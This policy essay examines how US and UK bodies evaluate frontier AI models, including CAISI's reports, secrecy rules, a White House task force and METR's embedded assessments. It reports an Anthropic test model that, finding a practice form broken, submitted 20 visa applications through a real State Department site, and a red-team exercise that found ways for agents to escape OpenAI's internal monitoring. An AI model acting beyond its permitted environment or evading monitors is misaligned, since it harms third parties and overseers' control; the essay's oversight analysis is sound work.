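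Specialists from other parts of the government can join these evaluations and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists the taskforce's members as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. An Energy Department scientist could therefore judge an answer that CAISI's own staff lacked the clearance or knowledge to assess.

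Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. Testers therefore need to get past a model's refusals to find out the worst it could do.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, CAISI also tested three American models for comparison. It tested them with their system-level safeguards off, meaning the separate filters that developers put around a model, but left on model-level safeguards, such as the tendency to refuse that a model acquires in training. The American models may therefore have been somewhat more capable than their scores indicate.

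The government has not disclosed the terms of the agreements or the tests the taskforce uses. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company may stop CAISI from publishing a finding, or how many of the 40 evaluations used classified material.

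### What the published reports let outsiders check

By early December 2026 the centre had published eight reports on particular models, based on NIST's list of the centre's releases plus one report missing from it. It wrote three of them with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body.

| Published | Models | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, with UK AISI | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology, hacking, software, safeguards |
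| December 2024, with UK AISI | OpenAI's o1 | Biology, hacking, software |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Abilities, cost, security, censorship |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Abilities, censorship |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek's V4 Pro | Abilities |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Abilities, hacking, safeguards |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Hacking |
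| September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Hacking |

When CAISI gave its total of more than 40 evaluations in May, it had published five of these reports, covering seven models. Even if each model counted as a separate evaluation, CAISI had published results for at most about one in six. If the total includes only models that companies submitted under the agreements, the share is at most one in twenty.

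The six reports since 2025 are all about Chinese models that anyone can download, or soon could. Outsiders need the government's help least with testing these models. For example, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published twelve days after CAISI's report on GLM-5.3, described Anthropic's own tests, in which simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but a sceptical reader could download the model and repeat the tests. Nobody outside the government and the company that developed it can do that with an unreleased American model.

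The choice of subjects also favours American companies. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it was clear that "American AI dominates". The findings may well be right. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes a similar gap in 2026. But someone who reads only these reports will learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones.

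In its 21-page report on GLM-5.2, CAISI was fairly open about its methods. It described each test, gave margins of error and explained how it had run the model. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check that it had set the model up properly. It combined the scores on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has a 91 percent chance.

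Outsiders can repeat only some of this work. Eight of the nine tests of ability in the results table are public, but all three tests of safeguards and security are private, including one that uses 30 malicious requests about hacking and another that uses sensitive questions about biology. Keeping such questions private makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to refuse exactly those. But readers then have to trust CAISI's report that GLM-5.2 answers more of the biology questions than American models do.

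Publication has already exposed one small discrepancy. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, the test built from Chrome flaws, with a standard error of 0.9. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the same model 24 percent on the same test without explaining the change. A different setup could account for the discrepancy, which doesn't affect the main conclusion that both Chinese models were well behind the best American ones.

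The most useful public data on American models are in the comparison columns of the GLM-5.2 report. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. CAISI had not published a separate report on an American model since December 2024.

That silence began long before the reported order to stop publishing. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected that American developers and researchers benefit from such findings (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). But the GLM-5.2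 report came out in July and two more followed, so any pause either did not cover reports on Chinese models or did not last.

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing results on whether Chinese models repeat official propaganda, although it is supposed to publish them "as appropriate" under the administration's own AI plan. CAISI's reports support his complaint. It measured such bias when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but included no such test in its report on GLM-5.2.

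The centre has published nothing on a particular model since September, but it has since released practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. Outsiders can criticise the draft guide's general methods in comments until February 22, 2027, but not what the centre found when it used them on American models.

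### Reporting to the White House

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns used to work. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

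On November 8 the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that President Trump had set up an AI task force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

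Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought a closer connection to the White House could bring the centre more attention and money. Their argument has merit, because the centre's work has often had little influence. Transformer reported that the centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted access to it, but that a struggle among the president's advisers decided the matter.

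There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders could hardly notice a change in results that the centre does not publish. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), U.S. senators suggested a reasonable compromise for one part of the problem. They asked the administration to explain in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, how it decides to limit access to advanced models.

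### What the British institute publishes

UK AISI is also close to its country's security agencies. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's $15 million, which includes part of a loan, and its staff at more than three times the size of CAISI's. Like CAISI, it cannot force a company to submit a model.

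Yet it has published results on a leading American model by name. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it reported that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of its expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also attempted "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

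Because UK AISI kept using the same network, outsiders could see how fast models were improving. By July the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and one model had finished the attack in six of ten attempts and another in seven. Kimi K3 finished it once. The two institutes also stated the test's limits, including that no one defends the network and that setting off alarms carries no penalty.

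UK AISI also withholds a good deal. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. In July 2026 it released figures on two named Chinese models along with some results from internal testing done in 2025, so at least part of its work reaches the public months after it is done. The joint report on Kimi K3 did not name the American models used for comparison, although CAISI had published such names and scores two weeks earlier. The British reports from 2026 described here are all about hacking, where an attacker learns little from a score about how to carry out an attack.

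Transformer counted several weaknesses credited to UK AISI in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models, and none credited to CAISI. The companies choose what goes into these documents, and anything that CAISI's partners found in a classified facility could not have appeared there, so the difference may not mean that UK AISI found more.

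## Access to what AI companies know

After the Second World War, scientists with the right clearances could see nearly everything the US government knew about nuclear weapons. The government had paid for the research and owned the plants, even those run by companies such as DuPont. Robert Oppenheimer's panel of scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission could ask for almost any American design or test result.

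Private companies own the newest frontier AI models, the records of how they trained them and the reports of what went wrong. A security clearance does not entitle anyone to see these. Even the government's early access to new models under Executive Order 14409 is part of a "voluntary framework", Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

One incident shows how much the government depends on companies for information. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy would not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May 2026 and the rest in August. Anthropic told the department about them on October 8. Before then, even an adviser cleared to read every intelligence report in Washington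 would probably have found nothing about the applications.

### Classified and proprietary secrets

| | Classified information | Proprietary information |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides who may see it | The agency that holds it | The company |
| Who is usually shut out | Non-citizens, and people whom no agency sponsors | Rivals, academics and most officials, whatever their clearance |
| Penalty for leaking it | Prosecution | Dismissal or a lawsuit, sometimes prosecution |
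| When the secrecy ends | Often after 25 years, with many exceptions | When the company chooses, or when someone else works it out |

When a developer shares proprietary information such as test results with the government, more officials can see it, but the public still can't. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal such information without legal authority, and an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold it. In 2019 the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly, to cover commercial information that a company normally keeps private and gives to the government on the understanding that it will stay private.

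Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that some information about its safety work could help malicious people and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies to a particular omission.

The two kinds of secrecy can also keep apart people who need to talk to each other. A cleared weapons scientist may know why a model's answer is dangerous but not how the developer trained the model. The engineer who trained it may be a foreign citizen who is not allowed to hear what the scientist found.

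### Who cannot get a clearance

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most background investigations, reported that a new Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2024 and early 2025. In 2004, Congress had set a goal of averaging 60 days for the fastest 90% of cases. Agencies can grant interim access or prioritize urgent cases. Without either, an AI researcher who started the process when the White House set up its 120-day AI task force in October 2026 would probably still be waiting when the task force finished.

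An agency or contractor has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance, and access normally ends with the job. CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) reported that the head of the chip company Nvidia lost his clearance when he resigned and had not regained it 11 days after the company reinstated him on November 23. He was without a clearance even though he presumably knew as much about Nvidia's chips as before.

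Some people who could get a clearance may not want one. Those who receive compartmented intelligence promise that, for the rest of their lives, they will submit any related writing for government review before publishing it. That is a heavy burden for an academic who makes a living by publishing.

As a narrow exception to the citizenship rule, an agency can approve a "limited access authorisation" for a foreign citizen with unusual skills that it urgently needs. This permits access to information classified up to Secret, but not to Restricted Data or most intelligence. The United States must also be able to release the information to the person's own country.

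The best-known evidence on how many AI researchers this affects comes from MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute. It studied researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States.

A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since some of these people have become Americans and some foreign citizens attend American colleges. If a third of those with foreign degrees are now US citizens, and everyone with an American degree is too, then 42 percent of the group (two-thirds of 63 percent) would still be ineligible. Naturalised citizens can also face obstacles, because investigators treat close relatives abroad as a possible source of pressure. A researcher with parents in China, for example, could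 face a longer investigation or a refusal.

### An open panel that works from published evidence

Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although as a Canadian he could not join an ordinary American panel that requires a security clearance. More than 100 experts contributed to the report. Over 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated members of its advisory panel. The British government provided the secretariat, but the writers had the final say over the text.

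They summarised published research and what companies had disclosed about their own models. For example, they reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. The public knows this mainly because the companies announced it. An open panel can repeat the announcement, but it generally can't inspect the test, ask what the model did in the worst case or find out which other companies ran a similar test and said nothing.

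Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that the pace of development can push them to put speed ahead of managing risks. The lack of proprietary information limited what the panel could conclude about the newest models, although it had more varied members than almost any panel with security clearances could have.

The report came out in February 2026. AI changes so quickly that a yearly report soon describes old models, and the team had tried to keep up by publishing two shorter updates the previous autumn. Publishing openly also did not guarantee an audience. Bengio confirmed to Time magazine that the United States, which had backed the first report in 2025, had declined to back this one.

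Anyone who thinks the panel misread a study can check it. The panel kept nearly all of its independence because it did not depend on any company for access. But it also got nothing from the companies that a careful reader could not have found.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House chose a body with much more power to get information from companies. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

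Under its charter, the task force must plan for AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture" (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). It must also report on AI's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. Trump promised that it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027.

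Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until March, advise the group as outsiders. Their role probably doesn't bring it under FACA. In a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that FACA doesn't cover a presidential committee of officials as long as no outsider has a vote or a veto. Rice and Sacks could therefore attend meetings and argue for a policy without the group having to publish minutes or balance its membership.

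### The science advisers' report

At its first official meeting, the White House's AI task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three areas: cyber security and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and research with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability".

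Trump appointed the council's first 13 members in March 2026, and most come from technology companies. The table groups them by their main business tie, using the posts listed in *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026).

| Field | Members |
|---|---|
| AI models and technology investment | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (Google), Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) |
| Chips, computers and cloud services | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle) |
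| Nuclear and fusion power | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
| Other businesses | David Friedberg (agricultural technology), Fred Ehrsam (neurotechnology) |
| University research | John Martinis (University of California, Santa Barbara) |

The eight people in the first two rows have a direct interest in how the government treats AI, and power companies hope to sell electricity to data centres. Such members can bring knowledge that academics lack, as they can on the Pentagon's boards. But they are mostly current or former chief executives. Earlier councils usually combined companies' heads of research with university scientists. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives. The White House said in March that it would appoint more members, up to a limit of 24.

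Sacks, one of the task force's advisers, was appointed co-chair of the council that the task force has asked for a report. The other co-chair is Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who attended the task force's meeting with AI companies in December.

The council is also less well informed than the list suggests. It had no executive from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) noted that Trump had left out Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Members from rival companies have good reason not to tell each other about failed safety tests. The hidden profile experiments showed that groups often overlook facts known to only one member even when everyone is free to speak, and some council members could be sued or dismissed for speaking.

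*President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, the White House order that set up the council, allows the chairs to ask members to obtain security clearances so that they can advise on classified matters. Clearances could give members access to intelligence on foreign hackers or weapons programmes, but they would not give Zuckerberg, for example, a right to read Google's test results. Earlier councils held public meetings under FACA. If this one does the same, outsiders will at least be able to challenge its reasoning on "accountability", the subject on which its members have most to lose.

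### Reporting incidents

The task force's most direct attempt to learn what companies know is its plan for incident reports. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the leaders warned companies that the task force would not tolerate "delayed notification". According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, they put Emil Michael in charge of a system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

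The task force called reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. But Aydogan (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force named no penalties or means of enforcement. Its first meeting also didn't discuss new laws or rules. By contrast, a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

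In November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This could make companies more forthcoming, but agencies would give up some power to punish them. There is a precedent in aviation, where American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. NASA publishes the reports with identifying details removed, so researchers elsewhere can look for patterns. A reporting system for AI incidents that kept every report inside the government would lose much of that benefit.

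On December 3 the task force and six companies agreed on dates for commitments the companies had made in a September accord. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by December 31. They must also announce a timetable for technical safety controls by then, and have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date.

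These promises are more specific than anything in the original accord, but they are still voluntary. The auditors have no deadline, so the first audits may come too late for the task force's report in February.

### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access to an AI company. The best-documented case is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key staff. In October 2026 Anthropic announced access for METR that was closer to an employee's. Six METR staff got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

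By then METR had spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the question for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

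METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

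This access let METR see how Anthropic's private report differed from its public one. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

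In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside panel reading only the public version of the risk report would have had much less reason to question Anthropic on this.

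### What the public gets to read

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove non-public information from them. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing this information protects Anthropic's business and may also slow a dangerous race, so it is hard to say which motive mattered more.

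METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had used this power and whether METR's findings depended heavily on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. By contrast, the intelligence agencies blacked out the issues on which JASON and their own panel disagreed about Havana syndrome.

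But the table can't settle a disagreement about what the evidence means. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it. A wider group of experts would be most useful on that kind of question, but they cannot see the material.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each agreed on a scope with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delays matter more in AI than in most fields because a company might release its next model before readers learn what was wrong with the last one.

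*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes an earlier test that shows what such access can achieve. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, which no published test score would have revealed. OpenAI has since started monitoring those runs for its most capable models.

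### How independent an embedded assessor can be

METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to refuse company money. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

Evaluators would find it harder to do without access than without money. An evaluator that criticises a company too sharply might not be invited back, and would then lose the knowledge that makes its opinion valuable. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic suggests that this risk has not silenced METR so far, but this is only one case, and Anthropic had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment.

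Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside the largest banks. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for its president. He found that examiners were too deferential to the banks and that staff hesitated to speak up when they disagreed with colleagues. METR lacks the examiners' legal powers and government salaries, so its independence depends more on its reputation.

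METR also works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff can compare how the two companies handle the same problem, which few others can do. But a flaw in METR's methods could affect its assessments of both companies. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other groups can repeat METR's work only if companies let them in too.

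Every outside group with deep access also gives hackers another way to steal a company's secrets, and a small non-profit may be easier to break into than the company itself. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used for public models and later probed its servers, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Putting government evaluators inside companies

Congress could replace these invitations with a legal right of access. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models both before companies use them internally and before they release them, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Testing before internal use would cover a gap in the present system, because a company can use a powerful model for its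 own research for months without releasing it.

Under the draft, the commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require companies to keep meaningful human oversight and to stay within limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. Evaluators enforcing such limits would need the kind of information that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

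A government evaluator can hold a clearance and work inside an AI company, so one person could compare a model's hacking ability with what foreign hackers are known to do. Neither METR nor the International AI Safety Report's writers could do that in their present roles. But an evaluator who knows both government and company secrets may not be able to publish either.

Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is delay. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. AI companies may have replaced their leading models several times by then.

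The evaluators would also answer to a political appointee. The White House removed CAISI's director after four days in April 2026, so officials might plausibly punish an unwelcome finding. Congress could reduce the risk by giving evaluators fixed terms and requiring them to report their findings to its committees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long moved its resident inspectors at American power plants to a new site after about seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

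Staffing would be expensive. If CAISI placed ten evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the accord, and each evaluator cost $300,000 a year (the ten and the $300,000 are assumptions), the annual bill would be $18 million, more than the centre's recent funding of $15 million for all its work. CAISI would also have to compete with the companies for these people, and many of the best candidates might not be citizens.

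Companies could object that the government would be taking their trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay for disclosing them. But it also ruled that the government owed nothing when a company had handed over data, knowing the terms, to get permission to sell its product. Congress could probably rely on that reasoning if it set out in advance what evaluators may see and publish. The security objection is harder to answer, because a spy who got into the government's testing centre might reach the secrets of every leading American developer.

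Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would have independent verification organisations do the testing, which would spread the secrets among them and keep the evaluators further from the White House. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a milder proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would make companies disclose how they use AI to build new models. Disclosure costs less than resident evaluators and needs no clearances. But the government would rely on each company's account of itself, and METR's comparison of Anthropic's two August reports shows how much can depend on which version a reader gets.
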